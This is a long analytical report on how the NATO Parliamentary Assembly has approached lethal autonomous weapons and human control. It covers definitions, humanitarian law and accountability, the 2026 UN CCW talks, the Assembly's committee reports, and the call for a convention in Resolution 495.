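# The NATO Parliamentary Assembly on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Human Control

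## The Assembly, autonomous weapons and the UN talks

The NATO Parliamentary Assembly is a consultative body of legislators from the 32 NATO countries. Parliamentarians founded it in 1955, and the treaty that created NATO does not mention it. It has its own secretariat in Brussels and budget, and NATO does not direct its work. For more than a decade, its members have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed these weapons at the UN in Geneva over the same period.

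### How the Assembly produces a text

The Assembly has about 280 members. Each national parliament chooses its own delegation, broadly in proportion to the strength of its parties. Larger countries have more seats, ranging from three for the smallest countries to 36 for the United States. Government ministers cannot be members. The whole Assembly meets every spring and autumn. During and between those sessions, members work in five committees on democracy, defence, economics, politics, and science and technology. The Science and Technology Committee has produced most of the Assembly's work on military AI.

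A member called the rapporteur drafts each report and presents it to the committee. The rapporteur usually brings a first draft to the spring session, listens to comments, and returns in autumn with a revised version, which the committee can amend before it votes. Until that vote, the draft expresses only the rapporteur's views. Afterwards it is a committee report, but the whole Assembly has not endorsed it, and a member who voted for it may well dislike particular paragraphs.

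A resolution has higher standing. It is a short list of policy recommendations, which a committee debates, amends and passes to the plenary, the meeting of all members. If the plenary votes for it, it becomes the Assembly's position, addressed to NATO governments and parliaments. Resolution 495 of November 2024 is the Assembly's main text on military AI. NATO's Secretary General customarily replies to resolutions in writing, but no government has to follow them. Any influence they have comes largely from the members, who can question ministers or vote on defence budgets at home.

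### Which weapons count

Lethal autonomous weapon systems have no agreed legal definition. Many governments and campaigners work from the description used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in the law of war. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, and whose users will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where.

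That uncertainty separates them from remotely controlled weapons. The pilot of an armed drone may sit thousands of kilometres away but still looks at a particular vehicle and decides to fire at it. The user of an autonomous weapon switches it on and leaves the rest to sensors and software, which compare what they detect with a target profile, such as the outline or heat signature of a tank.

Automatic weapons are harder to separate from autonomous ones. The usual distinction is that an automatic weapon gives a fixed response to a simple trigger, as a mine does to pressure, while an autonomous weapon interprets its surroundings. But a mine strikes without anyone choosing the target, and so does a ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles. Both could count as autonomous under a definition based only on function, although neither needs AI and armed forces have used them for decades.

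On 4 September 2026, states came closer to a common description of lethal autonomous weapon systems in the Group of Governmental Experts, which handles the subject under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group agreed to characterize such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes loss of life, without intervention by a human operating it. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis by Aurel Sari, calls the formula a mixed success. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. They would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The agreed wording requires only that the parts operate together, so in a network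 of sensors and launchers the boundary of the "system" could change from one strike to the next.

Shortly before the group adopted its report, the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, put an interpretation on record, which survives in an unofficial United Nations transcript. Under this interpretation, a system is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, from a category of targets within which the machine chooses, such as "any military truck on this road". A weapon that picks its own targets from a category is covered.

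### Meaningful human control

The British advocacy group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Definitions vary, but the common idea is that people must understand and influence an attack enough to answer for it. A soldier who has two seconds to approve each target on a screen, and no way to check it, has very little control. A naval officer may have a good deal of control without intervening after launch if the weapon is well tested and is sent against warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea for only ten minutes.

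The main alternative to the word "control" comes from the United States, where a 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Control" suggests that someone can still influence events after launch, whereas a commander can more easily exercise judgment entirely in advance, when deciding to deploy the weapon. The word "appropriate" also allows the level of judgment to differ between weapons. Supporters of the American wording value its flexibility, while critics object that almost any arrangement could satisfy it.

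In Geneva the two phrases gradually merged. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation that follows the talks, reported that at consultations in January 2026 one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that did not allow for either this or meaningful human control. By September the wording was "control and human judgment". States agree on this phrase, but much less on what it obliges them to do. Türkiye immediately stated its understanding that the words set no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

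The September report has replaced the December draft, but the draft's detail is still useful for showing how much control people can exercise without approving each strike. Much of this control comes before an attack. States should test the weapon in realistic simulations, train the people who will use it, and make sure they understand its limits. Commanders then restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. While the weapon is operating, it should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, for instance through real-time machine learning. It should also have a self-disabling mechanism or a way for people to deactivate it in time. After an attack, states must have procedures to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law, and to act on the findings.

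Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that, before adopting the final version, the group removed references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but the removals it describes are substantial. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition with the same aim, had told the group that users cannot adequately understand a weapon's effects without those last four qualities, and that this understanding is a key part of meaningful human control.

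### The law of armed conflict and the problem of accountability

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to these weapons. Three of its duties matter most here:

- Distinction: attackers must direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: they must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
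- Precaution: they must do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm, and must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is protected.

Proportionality is probably the hardest of these to automate. A classifier may recognise a tank, but the value of destroying it depends on the battle around it and can change within minutes.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States conduct these reviews themselves and seldom publish them. Some military powers, including the United States and Türkiye, are not parties to the protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. Autonomous weapons are harder to review because a software update can change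 how they behave after lawyers have approved them. The December draft addressed this by calling for a new review after any modification that significantly affects targeting. Sari points to a different problem with the September wording, under which equipment that is not a weapon might need a review because it could feed data to one.

A hypothetical case shows how responsibility can become hard to assign. An army launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. The commander has authorised it to search six kilometres of road for an hour and attack military trucks. An ambulance comes down the road with the same chassis as an army truck and mud covering its red cross, and the software classes it as a military vehicle. Nobody sees the image before the munition hits the ambulance and kills the crew and the patient.

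Intentionally attacking an ambulance is a war crime, but this commander did not intend to attack one. A prosecutor would need further evidence, such as test results showing that the software confused ambulances with trucks, and proof that the commander had read them and knew the road was an evacuation route. Even then, courts differ on whether recklessness is enough. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for crimes by subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine is of little help here because a munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. A military inquiry could more easily find that the commander took too few precautions, for example because an hour was too long or because nobody asked the medical services about their routes.

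The operator's responsibility depends on what the equipment allowed. An operator who had a live picture, a working abort command and several seconds to act could face disciplinary or even criminal proceedings for failing to stop the attack. If the operator had no link to the munition after launch, they did little more than carry out an order that looked lawful.

Developers are even further removed from the weapon's use. They may have finished the classifier years before the war, and they would rarely be criminally liable unless they knowingly helped someone commit a crime. A company that concealed bad test results could face civil claims or prosecution for fraud, but in some countries contractors have a defence if the government approved the specifications.

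The state is the most promising party to hold responsible. It is answerable for the conduct of its armed forces, and a claimant does not generally have to prove that any individual had a guilty mind. But a mistaken strike may be lawful if the forces did everything feasible to verify the target and the error was reasonable. The dispute would then be about earlier decisions: whether the state tested the weapon on ambulances, what its legal review covered, and why it fielded a munition that could not be recalled. If the state lost, it would owe reparation, but the victims' families might find no court able to order it.

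Several people may therefore have contributed to the deaths without any of them being criminally liable, which lawyers call the accountability gap. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the expert group in March that responsibility is possible only where there is meaningful human control. Sceptics reply that war has always included such cases, since a pilot who bombs an ambulance in an honest and reasonable error is not a war criminal either. That reply is fair on guilt but weaker on evidence, because investigators can ask a pilot what was visible from the cockpit, but can reconstruct a classifier's error only if the system was designed to keep the necessary data. The expert group cut traceability, among other terms.

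### The talks in Geneva

The CCW restricts particular weapons through five protocols, and 128 countries have ratified it. In 2013 its members decided to discuss autonomous weapons, and informal expert meetings followed each year from 2014 to 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. The review conference of December 2016 set up the Group of Governmental Experts.

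In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, the group's best-known early result. The principles affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to machines, and that states should review new weapons. They are not binding, and they do not prohibit anything or define human control.

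Progress since then has been slow, largely because the CCW decides by consensus, so one country can block a decision that all the others support. This applies to procedural decisions too. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting only if observers were restricted, and delegates ended up meeting informally.

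The UN General Assembly, a separate body from the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, votes by majority and has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that both humanitarian law and human rights law apply to these weapons, a wider legal frame than the one the expert group settled on. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a further UN resolution on 29 October 2026. These resolutions show the majority's position but are not binding.

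The expert group finished its latest three-year mandate with the report of September 2026. By Human Rights Watch's count, 76 states then supported negotiations on a treaty, and 70 of them were parties to the CCW, more than half its membership. The chair presented the report at a preparatory meeting the following week, and the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows that the delegations remained far apart. Austria wanted the agreed elements to become the basis for negotiations and warned that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

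The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and overran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiations with a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee had suggested 2028. Midway through the week, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control.

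States at the UN talks agreed to "elaborate" an instrument rather than negotiate one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the drafts changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the verb and the prohibitions, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, and some of this account relies on what delegates said in the corridors. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, confirms that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. The UN's disarmament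 chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could look half empty.

The decision is a small step forward from earlier mandates. States told the group to elaborate "possible measures" in 2021 (GGE on LAWS, 2022) and to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" in 2023 (CCW, 2025). The group's task is now the instrument itself, though its legal force is undecided and any one state can still block it. Løvold concludes that governments wanting binding rules will have to look outside the CCW. States negotiated the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 outside it, and neither Russia nor the United States has joined either treaty.

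## What the committee reports argued, from drones in 2012 to military AI in 2024

The Assembly was debating drones before the CCW took up autonomous weapons. In 2012 Pierre Claude Nolin, a Canadian senator, drafted the report *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles: Opportunities and Challenges for the Alliance* for the Defence and Security Committee. According to the Assembly's press text on the draft, preserved in sUAS News' *NATO Assembly Issues Report on Drones*, most drones then in service were unarmed, and the legal debate was mainly about American strikes on suspected insurgents in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen.

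Autonomy in the use of force came up only as a future ethical problem. According to the press text, ethical questions will grow more pressing as drones become more autonomous. The text also raises the question of whether robots can behave ethically, but it mentions no proposal for keeping humans in control. The committee had not yet approved the draft.

Two arguments about piloted drones have carried over to autonomous weapons. Defenders of drones held that operators who are in no danger may behave more ethically than soldiers under fire. People now make a similar case for autonomous weapons because machines feel neither fear nor anger. But a drone operator's calm helps because the operator still judges what to attack, and a machine's lack of emotion does little good if it cannot tell an ambulance from a truck. The second argument was that a state that risks no casualties may deter its enemies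 better, or may enter conflicts it would otherwise have avoided. The worry about entering more conflicts applies at least as strongly to autonomous weapons.

### The Tonin report of 2019

The Science and Technology Committee prepared for its work on AI with a visit to California in October 2018. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Artificial intelligence central to all future defence capabilities* (2018) describes what the 19 members heard. Google said its ethical principles had led it to opt out of working with the US Department of Defense. Brendan McCord, a Pentagon official, said that ethics and safety came first and that the military had to be at the forefront of building norms for AI. The members also learned that one company's software was saving the US Army about $23 million a year on maintaining its Bradley fighting vehicles. Much military AI does similar support work and plays no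 part in decisions to fire.

A year later Matej Tonin, who became Slovenia's defence minister in 2020, presented *Artificial Intelligence: Implications for NATO's Armed Forces*. The committee adopted it in London on 13 October 2019. According to the summary on the Assembly's web page, *Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Tonin, 2019), almost all defence experts agree that AI could affect "every sphere and degree of warfare". The report looks closely at AI that supports decisions and at autonomous robotic systems, and it surveys what armed forces in Europe and North America were doing. It treats the debate about lethal autonomous weapon systems as one of AI's "technical and non-technical challenges".

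The summary's two main takeaways are that the Alliance's leading innovators must invest in research to keep their position, and that the technology gap between allies must stay small enough for their forces to work together. It does not define lethal autonomous weapons or indicate which side of the debate Tonin took, and it does not cover humanitarian law, accountability or the CCW.

The second takeaway matters for human control because allies may follow different rules. Suppose that one ally requires an officer to approve each target, while another lets its missile battery select targets within a category, such as military trucks. If they share a sensor network, the stricter ally's radar data may trigger an attack that its own rules would not allow. Closing the gap in equipment would make this more likely unless the allies also agreed on rules for using it.

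*AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* (Hill, 2020) reported that NATO discussions of military AI were still at an early stage and that the allies had no agreed policy.

### The Clement report of 2024

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in July 2024. The strategy sets out six principles for responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In its plan for autonomous systems, NATO applies all six principles to systems that use AI.

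Reliability, explainability and traceability, three of the terms that the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva cut from its September 2026 report, were already NATO policy. Allies had therefore accepted among themselves much of what the Geneva text lost, though only as policy, which is easier to change than a treaty.

Sven Clement, a member from Luxembourg, wrote *NATO and Artificial Intelligence: Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities* after the 2021 strategy and the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Science and Technology Committee unanimously adopted the report in Montréal in November 2024. According to the brief summary in the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Annual Presidential Report 2024* (2024), Clement argues that armed forces' adoption of AI is an irreversible trend. He says NATO, as a democratic alliance, should therefore discuss how to balance political and military considerations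 so that its use of AI is ethical, legal and responsible "whilst reaping military rewards".

Allies can balance the disadvantages of a slower weapon against public trust, or a commander's freedom of action against a parliament's wish for oversight, but they must distinguish civilians from combatants whatever the military advantage of not doing so. Clement's sentence is compatible with this, since the balance it describes must secure legal use. But it does not specify how much human control the law requires, and the presidential report's summary includes no definition of autonomous weapons and no position on a treaty. The resolution drafted alongside the report is more specific about both human control and the UN talks.

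The published summaries suggest that the committee's emphasis changed. In 2019, Tonin said AI "could" affect all of warfare and called for investment. By 2024, Clement treated its arrival as certain and included the conditions of its use in the central recommendation. NATO's own policy had changed in the same direction, so the committee was partly following governments. Interoperability remained a concern throughout.

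### From military AI to uncrewed warfare

In October 2025 the committee returned to drones, adopting a report on uncrewed systems at its session in Ljubljana. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly (2025) introduces the report by observing that these systems are rapidly changing battlefield tactics. Clement presented an accompanying resolution. According to the German delegation's account of the session, the Bundestag's *71. Jahrestagung der Parlamentarischen Versammlung der NATO* (2026), the resolution took up the report's central findings, with an emphasis on innovation, interoperability, and ethical and legal frameworks.

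The whole Assembly adopted that text as Resolution 503. In it, the Assembly warns that the demand for rapid deployment must not lead armed forces to overlook international law or binding rules of engagement. It also asks governments to keep in mind the legal and ethical challenges of uncrewed systems, "including civilian oversight". The resolution doesn't mention lethal autonomous weapons or human control, although drones can be remotely piloted or autonomous.

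Resolution 503 also calls for soldiers to deal directly with developers, so that new versions reach the front quickly. This is sensible against an enemy who changes radio frequencies every few weeks, but it is hard to combine with legal reviews of weapons. If a developer changes the targeting software on Monday and a brigade wants to use it on Friday, somebody has four days to decide whether the change needs a new review and, if so, to complete it. The resolution urges allies to ensure that legal guidelines work "on the ground" but sets out no procedure for such a case.

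The committee moved further from the subject in its 2026 programme. It planned reports on research security, financing defence innovation, and directed-energy weapons such as lasers, but none on autonomous weapons. The directed-energy report comes closest because it covers defence against attacks by large numbers of cheap drones, which leave people very little time to decide.

### Does faster combat justify less human control?

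The case for letting some defensive weapons fire without separate human approval for each target is strong. The curve of the earth hides a missile flying at five metres from a ship's radar mounted 20 metres above the water until the missile is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, the missile will arrive in about 90 seconds, and at 850 metres per second, in just over 30. In that time the crew must detect the missile, recognise it and fire, preferably early enough to try again if they miss. If sixty drones arrived within two minutes, an operator would have two seconds for each. Requiring separate approval for each target would probably lead to the loss of the ship without giving anyone meaningful control.

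But this is a case for moving human control earlier. The captain can decide when to turn on the automatic mode, which directions it covers and what speed and height a target must have. The targets are also mostly uncrewed, although a crewed aircraft may still be mistaken for one.

In March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both of its crew. The Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile attacking the battery, and its operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. British investigators found that the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the battery lacked communications equipment that would have given it a fuller picture of the airspace. A human approved the strike but had little basis for refusing it. Better classification and a working communications link would have given the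 operators more control than ten more seconds to decide.

The argument is much weaker for weapons that search for targets. An army that sends a loitering munition to search a road for trucks chooses when to launch it, and the trucks do not threaten to strike anyone within seconds. Often the difficulty is jamming, which in Ukraine regularly cuts the link between a drone and its pilot during the final approach. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone needs about 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. If the pilot has already picked out a particular vehicle, software can follow it for those 18 seconds without choosing a target for itself. Jamming is therefore a better reason for autonomous guidance in the final approach than for autonomous target selection.

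Speed also affects attack planning, where AI can suggest targets faster than staff can check them. Suppose six officers each need 20 minutes to verify a target, so together they can check 18 an hour. If software proposes 60 an hour, either 42 must wait or the officers have only six minutes for each. In the second case, humans still check every target but have 70 per cent less time to judge it.

Critics of the Israeli army's use of AI argue that such a fast flow of suggestions may fall short of the duty to take all feasible precautions. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal for Jewish lawyers and jurists, replies that the army has procedures for approving attacks, with steps to confirm that a target is military and to minimise collateral damage. This reply is relevant, but its strength depends on how long officers spend on those steps, what evidence they see and how often they reject a suggestion.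 Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* warns that badly integrated systems could enable violations faster than oversight can respond.

AI can also make an attack slower. A Belfer Center paper describes systems that look for civilians or for protective symbols on humanitarian sites and pause an engagement when they detect a risk. Software that finds a target in ten seconds instead of ten minutes gives a commander nearly ten extra minutes to verify it, though whether the commander uses the time that way depends on orders and incentives.

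NATO's Science and Technology Organization released a study of meaningful human control on 14 January 2026, according to GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). The study's position, as summarised in Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, is that AI can speed up decisions, but the need for effective control and oversight grows as systems become more autonomous. As research, it does not commit the allies, but it fits the examples above better than the claim that faster weapons need less control.

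### Does restraint help if Russia and China do not follow?

Tonin calls for investment and Clement is interested in military rewards because both want NATO to keep its technological lead. Some people go further and argue that if Russia or China fields weapons that need no human approval, allies that refuse to do the same will lose to them.

Chinese progress in AI for logistics or intelligence analysis is a reason for allies to improve their own. A rival's investment in AI is a reason to give up human control over targets only if removing the human brings a large advantage in itself. It does in missile defence, but the advantage is less certain for a weapon that searches for people or vehicles, and the army using it accepts a higher risk of hitting civilians or its own troops.

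The history of arms control offers some support to both sides. Five allies near Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) withdrew from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 2025 and early 2026. Russia had never joined, and the five governments decided they might need mines to defend their borders. Their decision shows that one-sided restraint is fragile when a threat grows and the weapon is useful. By contrast, the United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, before there was a treaty. The Soviet Union later joined the treaty and secretly expanded its own programme. Washington did not resume its programme after learning of this, largely because it saw little military use for the weapons. Restraint seems to last when the state practising it gives up little.

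Limits on autonomous weapons are harder to verify than limits on mines. The same drone may wait for a pilot's command or attack by itself, depending on its software, and an inspector might find no difference in the airframe. A rival could therefore cheat without much risk of discovery. But the dependence on software also makes restraint less risky. Allies could continue to build drones, research autonomy and test defences against it while forbidding their forces to use certain modes. If a rival gained a serious advantage, they could change course faster than by starting a new weapons programme, though testing and training would still take time.

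A rival's violations also do not release allies from existing law. The Geneva Conventions apply "in all circumstances", so a Russian attack on civilians cannot make an indiscriminate NATO weapon lawful. Reciprocity matters more for new prohibitions that go beyond existing law. Russia opposes new restrictions. China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it described them so narrowly that the ban would not have covered most realistic systems. Its conditions included that nobody could stop the weapon after launch.

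*Navigating the AI frontier*, a peer-reviewed article on the war in Ukraine, argues that strong regulation of military AI is unlikely, especially through formal organisations such as NATO. Its reasons include the blurred line between civilian and military technology and the way the war has drawn civilian life into the fighting. This political forecast is plausible, but it does not show that restraint would be unwise, and it applies more to broad regulation than to a few narrow prohibitions.

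Allies would lose least by accepting those narrower rules. The rules could forbid weapons that select people as targets and weapons whose effects users cannot predict, while still allowing automatic defence against missiles and drones, so a ship's crew could keep its automatic gun whatever Russia and China decided. The ICRC has recommended similar rules since 2021, which would prohibit those two kinds of weapon and limit the targets, duration, area and scale of use for other autonomous weapons.

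## What the Assembly adopted: Resolution 495 and its call for a convention

The Assembly adopted Resolution 495, on the responsible use of AI in the military domain, in Montréal on 25 November 2024. The text appears in the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Policy Recommendations Adopted in 2024* (2024). Twelve preamble paragraphs set out the Assembly's views, and the thirteenth paragraph lists ten requests to governments and parliaments. In the third preamble paragraph, the Assembly reaffirms "the need to adopt an international convention" on the use of AI in lethal autonomous weapon systems, but none of the ten requests mentions a convention.

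### A call without a request

In Resolution 495, the Assembly states that a convention is necessary, but the verb "urges" applies only to its ten requests, none of which asks anyone to propose, negotiate or support one. This placement has no legal effect, since no part of a resolution binds governments, but it limits what members can do with the text. A defence minister asked by a member of parliament what the government had done about the resolution could answer on all ten points without mentioning a treaty.

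Four of the requests are mainly about adopting AI and making allies' systems work together. The other six deal at least partly with ethics, law or governance. In the last request, which is the closest to paragraph 3, the Assembly asks governments to continue supporting "inclusive and universal norms and standards" for military AI. A convention would be one such norm, but so would a voluntary declaration, and the word "continue" implies that governments' current approach is right. The Assembly also asks them to build on existing ways of regulating military AI while balancing military considerations against political priorities. A government could satisfy both requests by endorsing voluntary principles and opposing a treaty.

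In other texts the Assembly has asked for much more. In 2021, when it wanted allies to strengthen the treaty banning biological weapons, it made points that a member could raise with a minister. It named the treaty, complained that its support unit was "woefully underfunded and understaffed", and asked governments to explore a protocol for verifying compliance.

The Assembly has campaigned persistently for a Centre for Democratic Resilience at NATO headquarters. It requested the centre in three of the seven texts adopted in 2024 and again in its message to the 2025 NATO summit. In Montréal, a Croatian member, Dario Hrebak, raised the proposal with Boris Ruge, NATO's acting deputy secretary general. Ruge conceded that allies had no consensus on it, and a vice-president of the Assembly voiced the Assembly's disappointment. The failure to secure the centre after years of requests also shows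 the limits of the Assembly's influence.

The preamble still matters. The Assembly also used it to affirm human control over nuclear weapons, an issue its members surely care about. "The need to adopt" is also firmer than a promise to explore or consider. It puts on record the Assembly's belief that a convention is needed. A member who wants one can cite that, but cannot say that the Assembly asked governments to negotiate it.

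### What kind of convention?

Paragraph 3 describes a convention "governing the use of AI" in lethal autonomous weapons. One treaty might forbid letting machines select people as targets and require that a human be able to stop any other attack. Another might require only that armed forces test their software and train its operators. Both would fit this description, so a supporter of Resolution 495 could vote for either. Because the wording refers to AI, the convention might not cover a weapon that chose its targets using simple sensors and fixed rules, even if nobody could intervene once it was switched on.

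The resolution is stronger on legal form because it calls for a "convention", the term states normally use for a binding treaty. The Assembly therefore went further in 2024 than governments did in Geneva two years later, when they agreed to draw up an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding.

The Assembly did not choose a forum for the negotiations. When it voted, the Group of Governmental Experts was in the first year of its mandate to formulate elements of an instrument, and allied governments were taking part. The Assembly could easily have asked them to support negotiations under the CCW, and it would have been easy to check whether they did. Leaving out the CCW keeps other routes open, including a treaty negotiated elsewhere that Russia could not block, but nothing in the resolution suggests that the Assembly intended this.

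The resolution also does not name international humanitarian law, although it refers several times to legal challenges and guidelines. This omission matters less than it seems to, because humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons whether or not a resolution mentions it, and paragraph 6 includes it indirectly by reaffirming NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI. The first principle, lawfulness, covers humanitarian law and human rights law. The principle of responsibility and accountability calls for clear human responsibility, and governability calls for appropriate interaction between humans and machines.

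The resolution's omission of meaningful human control is more serious, because the Assembly called for a convention without taking a position on the main question that convention would have to decide. No existing treaty defines how much control people must keep over an attack, so a new convention would have to set that standard. NATO's principles do not set one, because "appropriate" interaction could mean approving each target or merely switching the weapon on.

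The Assembly was much clearer about nuclear weapons, affirming in paragraph 12 the need for human control over the decision to use them. This is an easier commitment for allies because only three of them have nuclear weapons, and all three had already promised to keep humans in control of their use. A nuclear launch is also a single decision at the top of a government, whereas an army may make thousands of decisions about conventional targets in a week, some of them in seconds. Paragraph 12 therefore doesn't show the Assembly's position on conventional weapons, such as a drone that selects a truck as its target.

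Two more paragraphs complicate the call for a convention. The Assembly warns that China and Russia are strengthening their armed forces with AI under fewer democratic and ethical constraints, and that they may not respect international initiatives on its responsible use. It cites a 2024 summit in Seoul on military AI, which China attended without endorsing the resulting Blueprint for Action. Since those principles were non-binding, China might well stay out of a treaty too, and the Assembly does not address whether allies should join one without it. Although supporters of a convention can quote paragraph 3, a government that prefers to wait for China and Russia can quote paragraph 11.

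The resolution also contains a good argument for a treaty, though the Assembly did not develop it. In paragraph 5, the Assembly observes that most international efforts to regulate AI do not apply to national defence. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Civilian rules will therefore not gradually extend to weapons, and governments that want binding limits on autonomous weapons will have to write them separately.

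### Who wrote paragraph 3?

Sven Clement, the rapporteur, presented the draft resolution to the Science and Technology Committee on Sunday 24 November, the day before the plenary vote. According to the German delegation's account, *70. Jahrestagung der Parlamentarischen Versammlung der NATO* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025), the committee discussed three amendments, adopted all three with changes of wording and approved the text unanimously. The AI resolution caused little dispute compared with two others at the same session, as members proposed eighteen amendments to a resolution on air and missile defence and fifteen to one on technology and prosperity.

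The unanimous vote is weak evidence of support for a treaty. The resolution does not ask governments to do anything about one, so a member whose government opposed a treaty could vote for the resolution without embarrassment. *NATO Assembly*, a news report on the plenary from the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, summarized the resolution as a call to harness the opportunities of responsible military AI.

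The German account does not identify who proposed the amendments or what they changed, so it is unclear whether paragraph 3 was in Clement's draft or came from another member. Two details suggest it may have been added later. First, it calls for a convention before the resolution describes the problems a convention might solve, which come in paragraph 4. Second, when Clement presented the accompanying report that Sunday, the stated aim was a universal standard for the military use of AI, which is closer to the last of the ten requests than to a treaty on one kind of weapon. Both are weak evidence, since rapporteurs also write paragraphs in an odd order.

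On 16 November, eight days before the committee met, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Paragraph 12 uses almost exactly the same words. A member may have proposed the paragraph after the Lima meeting, which would account for one of the three amendments, but the phrase was already common in diplomacy and could have been in the draft.

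The word "reaffirming" implies that the Assembly had called for a convention before. Resolution 472, *Reviving Arms Control in a Dynamic Strategic Environment* (October 2021), is an obvious candidate but contains no such call. The British member Nusrat Ghani drafted it for the same committee. The nearest passage is a request that allies jointly explore "preliminary rules-of-the-road, standards, and norms" for new military technologies. Two requests later, the Assembly asks for more spending on research into seven of those technologies, including AI and autonomy.

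Ghani's speech to the plenary confirms that autonomous weapons were not the concern. In *Reviving arms control in a dynamic strategic environment*, Ghani (2021) mentioned AI once, together with hypersonic weapons, for its effect on nuclear capabilities and strategic stability. The day before, in Lisbon, the committee had debated the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems, so its members knew about the problem but left it out of their recommendations.

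In Resolution 472, the Assembly asked allies to use NATO to work out "comprehensive, coherent, and united positions" for future arms control negotiations, a recommendation that Ghani singled out. A similar request in Resolution 495 would have strengthened it by asking allies to agree on a common position on autonomous weapons before each meeting in Geneva.

The word "reaffirming" in paragraph 3 may refer to an earlier call for a convention, perhaps in a resolution from 2018 or 2019, when the committee was beginning its work on AI. But no source has been established, and there may not be one. The Assembly can cite its own texts by number, as it did in May 2024 when a declaration on Ukraine recalled Declarations 474 and 482, but paragraph 3 cites nothing. Paragraph 6 also "reaffirms" NATO's principles on AI, which governments wrote, so the word does not always refer to the Assembly's own texts.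 The drafters may have meant only that the need for a convention was already widely accepted.

### How other parliamentarians and NATO have approached it

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had adopted a more detailed position 22 months earlier. Its members are national legislators from the 46 countries in the Council, Europe's main human rights organisation, which includes every NATO country except the United States and Canada. Its resolutions do not bind governments either.

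Resolution 2485 of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, dates from 27 January 2023 and opens with the ICRC's definition of these weapons. It came from the committee on legal affairs and human rights, with Damien Cottier of Switzerland as rapporteur, whereas the Montréal draft came from a committee on science and technology. This probably explains much of the difference between the two texts, since a legal committee starts with which weapons the law allows and a technology committee with what AI can do for armed forces.

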